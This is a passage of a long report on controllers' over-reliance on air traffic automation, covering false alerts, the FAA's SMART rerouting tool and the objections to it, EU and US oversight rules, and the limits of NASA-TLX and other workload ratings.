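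*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of part of West Africa, of which expert reviewers judged 313 to be false. That is about one alert a day but only one true alert every five or six months, so a controller there could work for a long time without seeing a true one. The study establishes how unreliable the alerts were, but it is much weaker evidence of how they affected controllers' reactions.

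Other figures depend on what counts as a useless alert. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of en route conflict alerts in the United States and 44% of those around airports were nuisance alerts. The NTSB's Washington report gives 81% to 87%, drawing on an analysis of 607 alerts by Allendoerfer and other researchers. Simple arithmetic suggests that the two estimates are compatible despite the difference.

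Among the 607 alerts, controllers did not respond to 44% of those around airports and 62% of those en route. When they responded, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. If these late alerts count as nuisances along with the ones that got no response, the nuisance rate is about 82% around airports and about 87% en route, almost exactly the NTSB's range.

The 67% figure is also good evidence against widespread over-reliance on last-minute alerts. If controllers usually act before a conflict alert, most of them can't be waiting for it to find their conflicts. The figure doesn't show whether controllers over-rely on detection aids that look 20 minutes ahead, because those may flag a pair of aircraft before the controller has considered it.

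A detection aid can also give mostly false alerts but rarely miss a conflict. Rein and colleagues report tests of the FAA's conflict probe on recorded traffic from its Washington center. Real traffic contains few conflicts because controllers resolve them first, so engineers shifted the timing of flights to create some. With its existing settings, the probe gave about nine false alerts for every true one, and the best new settings reduced this to about four. It missed almost no conflicts completely, although it gave late warning of some.

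In Meyer's terms, such a probe could produce low compliance and high reliance in the same controller. The test involved no controllers, so it can't show whether this happens.

### What accident reports can't show

Readers of the Washington report know which alert mattered, but the controller heard it after half an hour of repeated alerts without a collision. Hindsight also makes his question to the helicopter crew look much weaker than it may have seemed at the time, when the crew had already promised to keep clear and was promising again. In the Brazilian case, hindsight makes the number on the label stand out, though it was one number among many until the aircraft collided.

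Investigators also have to infer what a controller was paying attention to from radio recordings and from what people remember after a disaster. The NTSB assumed that the Washington controller was attending to whichever aircraft he was talking to. That assumption is reasonable, but investigators can't use it to tell whether a controller looked at an alert and misjudged it or had stopped noticing alerts.

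Four accidents are too few to support any general rate. They happened in four countries, two at cruising altitude and two at or near an airport, with different tools and staffing. All ended in collisions because every other safeguard had failed too. When an alert prompts a controller to turn an aircraft in time, there is usually no accident report.

Because incident records leave out the errors that controllers catch, it is impossible to work out from them how often controllers miss a tool's errors. Suppose controllers at each of two centers miss ten tool errors a year. If the tool made 1,000 errors at the first center and 20 at the second, controllers missed 1% of them at the first and 50% at the second. Both centers would have about the same number of incidents, but only the second would have an obvious problem with over-reliance.

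The tools in these accidents were also simpler than those now under development. The software in Brazil copied a level from a flight plan, and the alerts in Zurich, Haneda and Washington applied fixed rules to aircraft positions and movements. None of these tools recommended an instruction to the controller. The four accidents therefore can't show whether busy controllers would follow a wrong resolution advisory, or how they would cope with machine learning. Controllers can learn which situations set off false alerts under fixed rules, as those in Washington had with aircraft on diverging paths, but the errors of a system trained on data may be harder to recognize.

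## Advisory tools now in use or on trial, and what regulators and controllers say

In September 2026 the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI tool that forecasts where traffic will exceed what the airspace can handle. FAA staff use it to recommend different routes and departure times, but it does not advise the controllers who keep aircraft apart. A wrong forecast could leave a controller with too many aircraft, but it would not suggest an unsafe turn or climb. Tools that propose instructions for particular aircraft carry more of that risk, and most are still prototypes.

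### How a SMART recommendation reaches a sector

On 22 June 2026 the FAA announced a contract with Air Space Intelligence, a company whose software airlines already used. The FAA's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes two connected systems. One compares expected traffic with capacity across the country and will become the core system at the FAA's command center. The other, SMART, uses the same data to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the contract runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million.

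SMART combines about 200 streams of data. General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026) lists weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing among them. Daleo reports in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the forecasts could eventually reach six months ahead. The FAA introduced SMART on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports and extended it to all 22 en route centers on 10 November.

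The FAA says SMART identifies "potential conflicts", by which it means clashes between schedules and capacity, such as 40 flights due in an hour at an airport that can land 35. In air traffic control, the word usually refers to a prediction that two aircraft will come too close.

Suppose that at noon SMART forecasts that a line of storms will push flights into a sector, bringing it to 22 aircraft at 3 p.m. when it can handle only 18. According to Ryan, specialists in Washington analyze the output and send recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them on to the affected facilities. The specialists might recommend sending five flights, including aircraft B, around the other side of the storms. If the local managers agree, B will not enter the sector.

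Accounts differ on who makes the decisions in this chain. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that local controllers, rather than managers, make the final choice. General Aviation News quotes FAA officials who describe specialists studying the forecasts and devising recommendations themselves, while the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes software that keeps its own "planning recommendations" up to date. If the specialists mostly approve what the software proposes, they are in the same position as a controller with a resolution advisory.

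### Which over-reliance findings apply to SMART

The controller handling A doesn't have to judge the forecast and may not know there was one. The people who could over-rely on SMART are the specialists, command center staff and local managers. They usually have hours to question a recommendation, so experiments in which people had seconds to judge two aircraft, or to take over from automation, are a poor guide to what they will do.

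The gradual decline in checking probably does apply, because it requires only advice that is usually right and other work to do. It may be harder to interrupt in planning than at the radar, because a controller who accepts a bad turn can watch the aircraft converge, while a planner may never learn that a forecast was wrong. In the example, diverting five aircraft would leave 17 in the sector if the forecast was correct, but 12 if only 17 had been coming. In the second case, five crews would have flown extra miles for nothing, but the controllers would have an easy afternoon and the plan would look like a success. Someone could discover the mistake by comparing the forecast with the traffic that arrived, but the staff on duty would have little reason to.

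A forecast of 16 aircraft when 22 are coming is more dangerous. If SMART gives no warning, planners who trust it do nothing, which is an omission error. The sector controller then gets the extra traffic and has less time to verify anything else, including what the conflict detection aid shows or fails to show. Planners who rely too much on SMART can therefore put a controller who has never used it in the conditions in which people in the laboratory missed more failures.

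Putting all the data on one platform has a similar drawback. The FAA says staff previously had to search numerous screens and spreadsheets, so SMART should save them a lot of work. But someone who gets the weather from one system and the traffic from another may notice when the two conflict. The Delft participants who found a false aircraft position did so by comparing two sources. SMART's users could lose this check unless they can still see the original data separately.

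Several levels of review offer less protection than they seem to if reviewers at each level trust the previous one. If the specialists, the command center and the local managers each independently caught 70% of wrong recommendations, only 2.7% would get past all three. If the command center and the local managers assumed that the specialists had already done the checking, and each caught just 10% of what reached them, 24% would get through. Local managers know their airspace best, but they have the most reason to believe that someone else has checked the recommendation.

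The results published so far can't show whether any of this is happening. According to Ryan, staff had used SMART to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, and the average flight saved 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, out of the more than 45,000 the FAA handles. The figures don't include recommendations that staff rejected or that turned out to be wrong. Even 180 good results in a row would be weak evidence against rare errors, because if one recommendation in 200 were wrong, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing no mistake in 180.

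### The FAA's case and the objections

The FAA's main safety argument is that SMART does not separate aircraft. Its fact sheet calls the tool a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that, before the contract, a participant said the project was not focused on "safety critical functions". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "hell no" to the suggestion that AI might replace controllers, as quoted in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*.

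On 13 November, three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures across the country. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool has no direct data feed into air traffic control. Keeping the systems separate limits the damage from a software crash, but a bad recommendation can still affect the sector if people accept it.

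The FAA also expects SMART to reduce delays, ease controllers' workload and increase capacity. The last two aims may conflict. Suppose traffic in a sector alternates between 24 aircraft, which is too many, and 12. Spreading the flights evenly would give the controller 18 throughout, which removes the overload but also the quiet periods. If the FAA then schedules more flights because it trusts the forecasts, the sector has no spare capacity when a forecast is wrong.

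Controllers' representatives have not opposed the technology itself. In April 2026 Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, welcomed the prospect of a system that would ease controllers' burden and called new technology a "force multiplier" (Michigan Public, 2026). By November the union was complaining that the FAA had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance.

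That complaint is relevant to over-reliance as well as to labor relations. People who help test a tool see it fail, and an early failure made the life-support students more careful. Staff who first use SMART after developers have fixed its obvious faults may see only good advice for months.

In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. They said some frontline staff had heard about it only days before the launch, or not at all. Citing Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, they wrote that people tend to over-rely on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked. That general tendency is well supported. However, the evidence that heavy traffic makes it worse for working controllers is more limited than the letter implies, and SMART's immediate users are planners. The lawmakers'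 concern about training is easier to defend, because staff need to know a tool's weaknesses to judge when to question it.

The same letter asks how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations, whether controllers can override one that local managers have accepted, and whether anyone records such overrides. It also refers to a 90-day evaluation planned before any wider deployment, but the FAA deployed SMART nationwide after 50 days. Ryan notes that the agency's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

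By 2 October, Representative Don Beyer had spoken to the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, and said the conversation had eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). But a week later he was among the lawmakers who asked the FAA to pause use of the tool, according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026). On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again, saying they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the system. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment, and asked for a reply by 30 November.

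The heads of Delta and American supported SMART, BigGo Finance reports, but airlines had also warned that an abrupt change could cause unnecessary cancellations. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that other critics accept that the tool may be useful but say it won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

Alaska Airlines has longer experience with Air Space Intelligence's software. Its dispatchers, who plan and follow the airline's flights, doubted the software at first. In NPR's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the airline's Bret Peyton says they came round fairly quickly once they saw results, which were "pretty immediate". Good results are a sensible reason to start trusting a tool, but they also lead people to start checking it less. Skeptics in the same report question how the software will cope with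 the whole country's traffic, and one airline's experience isn't enough to tell.

### Tools closer to the controller

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026, eight months before SMART's launch, that the tools then in operation for controlling individual aircraft did not suggest actions. SMART does recommend actions, but to planners, who might divert five flights at noon. That is a different job from the controller's, who may have to turn an aircraft within three minutes.

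Arrival sequencing tools are harder to reconcile with Carvell and colleagues' statement. These tools work out the order in which aircraft should land and when each should pass certain points on the way in. A controller might see that an aircraft needs to lose two minutes, and then choose whether to slow it or give it a longer path. The FAA's arrival software, already in service, can also suggest a speed to an en route controller, but to deliver the aircraft on time rather than to resolve a conflict. The controller still has to check that the new speed doesn't bring the aircraft too close to another. The statement therefore holds for resolving conflicts, but is too broad if it covers every tool a controller uses.

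| Tool | What it suggests | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Routes and departure times | Local facilities, after two earlier reviews | In use at all 22 US en route centers |
| Conflict detection aids | Nothing; they identify the aircraft at risk | Controller | In use |
| Arrival sequencing | Landing order and times, sometimes speeds | Controller | In use |
| ARGOS | Instructions for individual aircraft | Controller, possibly software in simple traffic | Prototype in January 2026 |
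| Project Bluebird agents | Nothing; they control simulated traffic themselves | Software, with instructors assessing it | Research |

EUROCONTROL is developing ARGOS at its center in Maastricht, which controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and northwest Germany. The software is meant to work out instructions and perhaps eventually to send some of them itself when traffic is simple. While it only advises, the most relevant evidence comes from the simulations with resolution advisories. If it begins to act alone, controllers will have to supervise it and know at every moment which aircraft it is handling. With the simple traffic handed to the software, they would also lose the routine work in which they practice finding solutions and be left with the difficult cases.

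Project Bluebird goes further than advisory tools, in simulation. NATS runs it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to develop AI agents that can control traffic. Carvell and colleagues gave the agents simulator exercises from the course that British trainees take and had human instructors assess their performance. This is a more demanding test than counting how often aircraft come too close, because an instructor can fault a plan that works only by luck.

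Passing such a course would show that an agent can control the traffic in the exercises, but not that a controller supervising it could catch its mistakes. The instructors' only job during an exercise is to look for faults, while a working controller would also have to answer pilots and watch other aircraft. Controllers might also trust the agent because it works the way they learned to work as trainees, the risk Westin raised about tools that imitate a controller's style.

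### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mentions automation bias by name. High-risk systems carry the Act's strictest duties for permitted uses. Providers must design them so that overseers can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, and can disregard or override it.

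Article 14, however, applies to air traffic control mostly indirectly. The Act's list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. For aviation, the Act requires the European Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing new rules under existing EU aviation law. The maker of an advisory tool for controllers would therefore be bound by the duty on automation bias through aviation rules, if those rules adopt it, rather than through Article 14 itself.

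The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is preparing such rules, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on a first set of detailed requirements for trustworthy AI. Its guidance classifies AI applications by how they share work with people. Level 1 covers systems that assist people, including by supporting their decisions, while Level 2 covers teams in which the AI also makes some decisions and acts on them under human supervision. A resolution advisory would normally fall under Level 1, but ARGOS would go beyond that level if it sent its own instructions. In the guidance, EASA also asks developers to decide in advance which data they will record to keep assessing a system's safety once it is in service.

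These levels describe how a developer intends people to use a system, but their habits can change after it enters service. A Level 1 tool becomes closer to automatic control if controllers stop checking its suggestions.

In the United States, the sharpest dispute is over a 2025 White House budget office memorandum on how federal agencies use AI. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, lawmakers point out that the memorandum counts AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their effects with an independent review, and train their operators. An agency that thinks a listed system is not high-impact must explain why in writing. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had met these requirements for SMART or explained in writing why they did not apply. They also asked whether it had completed its usual safety assessment, in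 which staff identify the hazards of a change before making it.

The memorandum's general test is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. The FAA could argue that SMART only supports planning and that people make every decision. That argument is reasonable if staff examine each recommendation and often change it, but if they accept nearly all of them unexamined, the output is the basis for the decisions even though staff formally make them. The FAA would need to know how far its staff rely on SMART before it could classify the tool properly.

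The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Civil Aviation Authority relies mainly on existing safety regulation, together with general principles such as transparency and accountability.

None of these rules sets a measure of over-reliance that an air traffic service must track once a tool is in use. Article 14 is about making people aware of the risk. EASA's guidance and the American memorandum both call for monitoring in service. A regulator could interpret that to include how people use a tool, but a provider could also comply by tracking only the software's accuracy. An accurate tool would then pass every review even if its users had stopped checking it.

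Lawmakers have asked whether the FAA records which recommendations staff accept and which they override. Such records would help in assessing over-reliance, but acceptance rates alone would not reveal it, because careful staff would also accept most of a good tool's recommendations.

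## What the NASA Task Load Index and other workload ratings can show

Researchers testing a new tool for controllers usually ask the controllers to rate their workload, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed the questionnaire, about a tenth of them on air traffic control. Lower ratings normally count in a tool's favor, but controllers may also be working less hard because they have stopped checking its advice.

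### How the score works

Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations, to choose six sources of workload. After a task, a person rates each from 0 to 100. Five of the scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor because good performance usually goes with lower workload.

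The person also compares the six scales in pairs, of which there are fifteen, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. The overall score is the sum of each weight times its rating, divided by 15:

score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

The table gives invented ratings from one controller after a busy hour without a tool, and after a similar hour with a tool that suggests how to resolve conflicts.

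| Scale | What the controller rates | Weight | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 5 | 80 | 45 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Time pressure | The pace of the work | 4 | 75 | 40 |
| Performance | Success in meeting the goals (0 is good) | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Effort | How hard it was to reach that performance | 3 | 70 | 35 |
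| Frustration | Stress, irritation, discouragement | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| **Weighted score** | | 15 | 67.3 | 36.7 |
| **Unweighted score** | | | 50.8 | 28.3 |

Without the tool, the products of weight and rating are 400, 0, 300, 60, 210 and 40. Their sum, 1,010, divided by 15 gives a score of 67.3. The unweighted version, often called Raw TLX, is the plain average of the six ratings, which is 305 divided by 6, or 50.8. This is lower partly because the rating of 10 for physical demand, which had a weight of zero, now counts as much as the others.

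The performance scale is easy to misread. A controller who took 100 to mean good would enter 70 instead of 30, which would raise the weighted score by about five points. The questionnaire is otherwise quick and easy to use. Hart and Staveland's participants gave the six ratings in less than a minute and chose the weights in two minutes or less.

### Why a lower score is ambiguous

Hart and Staveland define workload as the burden on a person of achieving a particular level of performance, so it depends on what the person does as well as on the traffic. They note that people facing very high demands can reduce their workload by dropping tasks, lowering their standards or refusing to try any harder. Checking advisories is one of the easier tasks for a busy controller to drop, since no pilot is waiting for it.

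Suppose the tool in the example gives 20 resolution advisories in the hour, and that finding each solution by hand used to take a minute. One controller verifies each advisory for 20 seconds, for a total of just under 7 minutes. Another accepts each one after 3 seconds, for a total of 1 minute, and spends the other 6 minutes on pilots' requests. The tool spares both controllers most of the 20 minutes of work, and both could honestly give the ratings in the last column. The drop from 67.3 to 36.7 is useful relief for the first controller, but part of the second controller's drop comes from no longer checking the advisories.

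The performance scale can't separate them because it records how successful people think they were. If the second controller accepted a wrong advisory and it had no consequences, the rating would still improve from 30 to 20.

The life-support students who had an aid also reported less workload as a group, although only some of them had checked its diagnoses fully.

A high score is easier to interpret as a warning. According to Hart and Staveland, people who feel overloaded may rush their responses and drop tasks, even when the demands are objectively low. So a controller's rating may be high before a lapse in checking and low afterward. If a controller scores 67 in the first week with a tool, then stops verifying its advice and scores 37 in the second, a service provider that looks only at the scores will think the problem has gone away.

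### Ratings given during the task

The NASA-TLX usually produces one set of ratings for a whole session, however much the traffic varied. Suppose a controller instead rates workload from 1 to 10 every five minutes. In one hour, ten of the ratings are 3 and two are 9. In another, all twelve are 4. Both hours average 4, but only the first includes ten minutes in which the controller probably had no time to verify anything. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review of workload measurement in human-computer interaction research, points out that it is unclear how far a single rating reflects peak, average or total workload.

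Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) and the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) collect ratings repeatedly while people work. *Air Traffic Controller Workload* (Stein, 1985) reports a study in which ten controllers worked one-hour simulations designed to produce low, moderate and high workload. Their ratings rose with the difficulty of the work. On the original ATWIT scale, 1 and 2 mean that the controller has completed all tasks, 3 to 5 that there is little chance of error, 6 to 8 that there is some chance, and 9 and 10 that the controller is likely to miss tasks.

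Fincannon and Ahlstrom (2014), in *Scale Size of the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT)*, pooled 15 studies and found that workload ratings closely followed the number of aircraft. The average correlation was 0.85 for the ten-point scale and 0.73 for a later seven-point version. They recommend the ten-point scale, but the seven-point version had also dropped the descriptions of what the numbers meant, which may be why its correlation was lower.

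This is good evidence that controllers' ratings reflect the demands on them. But if a rating mostly follows the number of aircraft, a provider could learn much the same by counting aircraft. Ratings are more informative when they depart from that pattern. A controller who used to rate workload at 6 with 18 aircraft in the sector and now rates it at 3 has found an easier way to do the job, perhaps by using the tool better or perhaps by no longer checking it. Such changes can be hard to see because controllers tend to use only the low to medium part of the scale.

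ATWIT ratings may also fail to reveal over-reliance, even though the scale's wording covers the risk of missing tasks. Controllers can report that risk only if they are aware of it, and someone who has gradually stopped verifying advisories may no longer think of verification as a task.

Repeated ratings also interrupt the work, and they disrupt it most when the controller is busiest. This matters less in a simulation than in a live sector. *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, an explanatory article, notes that researchers have not used ISA in field trials, largely because such trials are rare in air traffic control. It also describes a related method that Airbus used on prototype airliners. An observer on board prompted the pilots to press one of four keys when their tasks changed significantly, or about every three minutes. The observer also rated the pilots' effort and noted their errors.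 A controller's rating of 3 would be more informative if someone had independently recorded what the controller was doing at the time.

### Questionnaires written for automation

A workload rating doesn't measure whether controllers trust the tool or know what the traffic is doing. The questionnaires from EUROCONTROL's *SHAPE* project (Solutions for Human-Automation Partnerships in European Air Traffic Management) cover both, along with teamwork and workload. One questionnaire, AIM, assesses how a change in automation affects mental workload, and EUROCONTROL (2004) first tested it in a pilot study. Another, SATI, measures controllers' trust in computer tools. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003) describes its development.

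Adding trust ratings to workload ratings does not show whether a controller has stopped checking a tool. High trust and low reported effort could come from a controller who has stopped checking or from one who has a good tool and checks it efficiently. Trust is also a poor guide to behavior, since the life-support students kept checking even after their trust in the aid had recovered.

EUROCONTROL proposed two measures of situation awareness under the name SASHA. One is a questionnaire about elements of awareness that controllers had identified as important. The other is a set of queries that controllers answer while they work. The queries come closer to testing whether controllers check the tool's advice, because an answer about the traffic can be right or wrong. If the tool suggests climbing aircraft A to 37,000 feet, where it would meet aircraft C, an observer could ask the controller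 which other traffic is near that level. A controller who accepts the climb but can't name C has missed the information needed to reject it. However, the question may prompt the controller to look for that traffic.

People's ratings of their own awareness are less dependable. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched for hazards around a simulated self-driving car and a drone, using screens, a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was, or both. They rated their overall awareness higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone, and their NASA-TLX workload did not rise. The vest may have made the hazards clearer, but the paper cites an earlier comparison in which ratings on the same awareness scale were linked more closely to people's confidence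 than to what they knew.

The study also illustrates why a workload score can't be used as a measure of awareness. People reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone, which was harder to monitor. With the vest, awareness rose but workload did not. Hart's review found the same inconsistency across studies. Some reported that awareness rose with workload, some that it fell, and some that the two were unrelated.

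### Relying on memory

Hart and Staveland recognized that a rating given after a task depends on what people remember of the task. People seldom put their impressions of workload into words, and each moment's impression replaces the last. A controller who rates an hour that ended quietly may give too little weight to a rush in the middle.

The main argument for trusting workload ratings is that they are consistent. When participants repeated the same tasks four weeks later, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83. This supports using the ratings to compare tasks, although people could forget the same parts of a task both times they rate it.

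Some other distortions are easier to prevent. Hart and Staveland found that people gave ratings about seven points higher on a computer than on paper, so a provider that switched from paper to computer when it introduced a tool could miss a real fall of seven points. Hart also warns that a very different experience just before a rating can affect it, and that people adjust how they use the scale to the range of tasks in a study. A moderately busy hour may seem easy after an overwhelming one. Researchers can reduce these effects by giving everyone the same examples of low and high workload and by varying the order of the sessions.

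Memory is a bigger obstacle to detecting over-reliance than to measuring workload, because controllers will probably remember being rushed but are much less likely to remember an advisory they didn't check.

### Turning six ratings into one number

*Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) shows that anyone who answers the fifteen comparisons consistently will produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the example. The most important scale gets a third of the total weight and the least important gets none, even if the person thinks all six matter almost equally. People can give two scales the same weight only by contradicting themselves, for instance by preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

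Many researchers leave out the NASA Task Load Index's weights. Hart looked at 29 comparisons of the two versions and found the unweighted one sometimes more, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive to differences between tasks. Babaei and colleagues treat the unweighted version as the recommended method. Virtanen and colleagues think leaving out the weights is justified only when the six scales are about equally important, which is hardly true of mental and physical demand at a radar display.

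One recommended alternative is the Swing method, in which raters give 100 points to the most important scale and up to 100 to each of the others. Suppose the controller in the example gives 100 points each to mental demand and time pressure, 60 to effort, 40 to performance, 20 to frustration and none to physical demand. The scores become 67.8 without the tool and 36.9 with it, compared with 67.3 and 36.7 under the earlier weights. A better weighting method would barely change the result here, and it wouldn't show why the score fell.

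A deeper objection is that it may not be valid to average the ratings. On a thermometer, the step from 30 to 40 degrees is the same size as the step from 70 to 80. Hart and Staveland conceded that their ratings might lack this property, which defines "interval" data. Babaei and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Estes in which the relationship between workload and ratings followed an S-shaped curve. If so, the example would not show that the tool had cut the controller's workload by nearly half.

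Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) found in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* that analysts can usually treat the separate scales as interval data when studying groups, but only as rankings when studying one person. They concluded that both ways of combining the scales are mathematically meaningless and advised analysts to keep them separate. If a single controller's effort rating falls from 70 to 35, an analyst can therefore conclude that effort fell, but not by how much.

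Hart defends the total score by arguing that the six scales often rise and fall together because they all measure parts of the same thing. In the original validation study, the six ratings together explained 78% to 90% of the variation in people's overall workload ratings. So the total may still rank tasks sensibly. But the same people gave both sets of ratings, so the result doesn't show that either measure is accurate.

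Anyone looking for over-reliance has a practical reason to keep the scales separate. In the example, the weighted score falls by 7 points whether effort falls by 35 points or time pressure falls by about 26. The drop in effort suggests that the controller may be checking less, whereas lower time pressure suggests more time to check. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites a similar warning that a combined score can obscure what is causing the workload. The pattern most worth investigating would be a fall in effort while time pressure stays high, because the controller would be doing less even though the traffic had not eased.

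### When ratings and performance diverge

People can perform equally well with very different amounts of effort. Babaei and colleagues describe how people keep up their performance by working harder or changing their goals, so a rise in demand may not show in the results. Performance can also affect ratings, since people who notice themselves failing may rate the same task as harder. A task that looks undemanding can also get a high rating. Hart's example is watching for rare events, which people can find very hard work because it is so boring. A controller supervising a reliable tool on a quiet night might therefore report high workload despite having plenty of time to check its advice.

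Critics see such mismatches as a sign that different methods of measuring "workload" may not all measure the same thing. Babaei and colleagues tested the NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire in an experiment, and found little evidence that the two agreed or that either was sensitive to the differences that mattered in a computer task. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) rates the NASA-TLX at 38% against a checklist of good practice in developing scales. In 2014 *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* documented how its use had grown rapidly while many other questionnaires were short-lived. Babaei and colleagues cite that paper's suggestion that the NASA-TLX owes some of its popularity to the NASA name.

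Hart answers that designers need workload ratings because performance doesn't show how much effort it took. If two displays lead to equally few conflicts but one leaves controllers exhausted, the ratings give designers a reason to choose the other. That is a good argument for collecting ratings alongside other evidence. The close link between ATWIT ratings and aircraft counts also suggests that workload ratings are more dependable in air traffic control than in the office tasks that worry Babaei and colleagues. But neither point shows how to infer from a rating how well a controller checked a tool's advice.

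There is also no agreed score at which workload becomes dangerous. Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from a "redline" that would apply across different tasks. Babaei and colleagues cite one review of 556 papers in which NASA-TLX scores averaged 42, and another of 237 papers in which they ranged from about 6 to 89. The score of 36.7 in the example is a little below the average of 42, but that doesn't mean the workload was safe.

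Some researchers think the questionnaire also leaves out work that automation creates. Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, developed a version for cars that drive themselves but sometimes hand control back, with separate questions for supervising the automation and for taking over. When 25 students completed both questionnaires after a simulated drive, the overall scores had a correlation of 0.6, but the two sets of time pressure ratings were almost uncorrelated, as were the two sets of performance ratings. The sample was small, and the students had switched between manual and automated driving several times before giving a single set of ratings. A version for controllers could have a separate question for the work of verifying advisories. A low rating on that question would be a reason to check how often the controller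 had verified them, because it could mean either that verifying was easy or that the controller had seldom done it.

### Forecasting ratings with simulated users

In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) tried to predict NASA-TLX ratings before anyone performs a task. They recruited 162 people to write emails, shop on a mock website or solve a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did an ordinary version of the task, a more complex one, and one made harder by poor presentation. AI agents then estimated the ratings for the same tasks.

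The agent's estimates were best when the researchers told it to imagine being a person and had it do the task first. The estimates' correlation with average human ratings reached 0.834 on the chatbot task, but the absolute scores were often far off. For the ordinary email task, people's ratings averaged 48 out of 100 and the agent's averaged about 10. Kuo and colleagues therefore recommend using some human ratings to adjust the estimates.

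The agents were also wrong about what made some tasks hard. On the website, people found poor presentation more demanding than added complexity, with average ratings of about 33 and 26. The best agent rated them in the opposite order, at about 25 and 31. It had missed one source of irritation, that product names appeared only when the user pointed at the pictures.

A developer could use such forecasts to find obvious problems in a controller's display before booking controllers for a simulation. Using them to choose between two finished displays would be risky, because that often means weighing one kind of difficulty against another. Also, none of the tasks involved watching traffic while something else demanded attention. Even a perfect forecast would only predict the ratings controllers would give, so a predicted score of 36.7 would be as ambiguous as a real one.

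### Using ratings to decide where to look

A service provider can learn most from workload ratings if it starts collecting them before introducing a tool, then gives the same questionnaire to the same controllers in similar traffic afterward. It could use high ratings for mental demand and time pressure to identify the sectors and times of day in which controllers are most likely to fail to check the tool's advice, since people in the laboratory missed more automation failures when they had other tasks to do at the same time. The provider could then, for example, add a second controller at those times, even without knowing whether anyone had stopped checking.

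A sharp fall in effort ratings is a reason to examine controllers' behavior, but it is weak evidence that their checking of the tool's advice has lapsed. Suppose checking lapses in 10 of 100 sessions with a new tool. Effort ratings fall sharply in 8 of those 10 sessions, but also in 45 of the other 90, where the tool has made the work easier. A provider that examined all 53 sessions would find lapses in about 15% of them, compared with about 10% if it picked sessions at random. It would also miss two of the ten lapses.

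With a less helpful tool, a drop in reported effort would be stronger evidence of over-reliance, because there would be fewer other explanations for it. With either tool, the ratings would not measure automation bias itself, since controllers can report the same effort whether or not they checked the tool's answer. To identify the 8 lapses among the 53 flagged sessions, someone would have to find out what the controllers did before they accepted the advice.

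## Detecting over-reliance from interaction records and seeded errors

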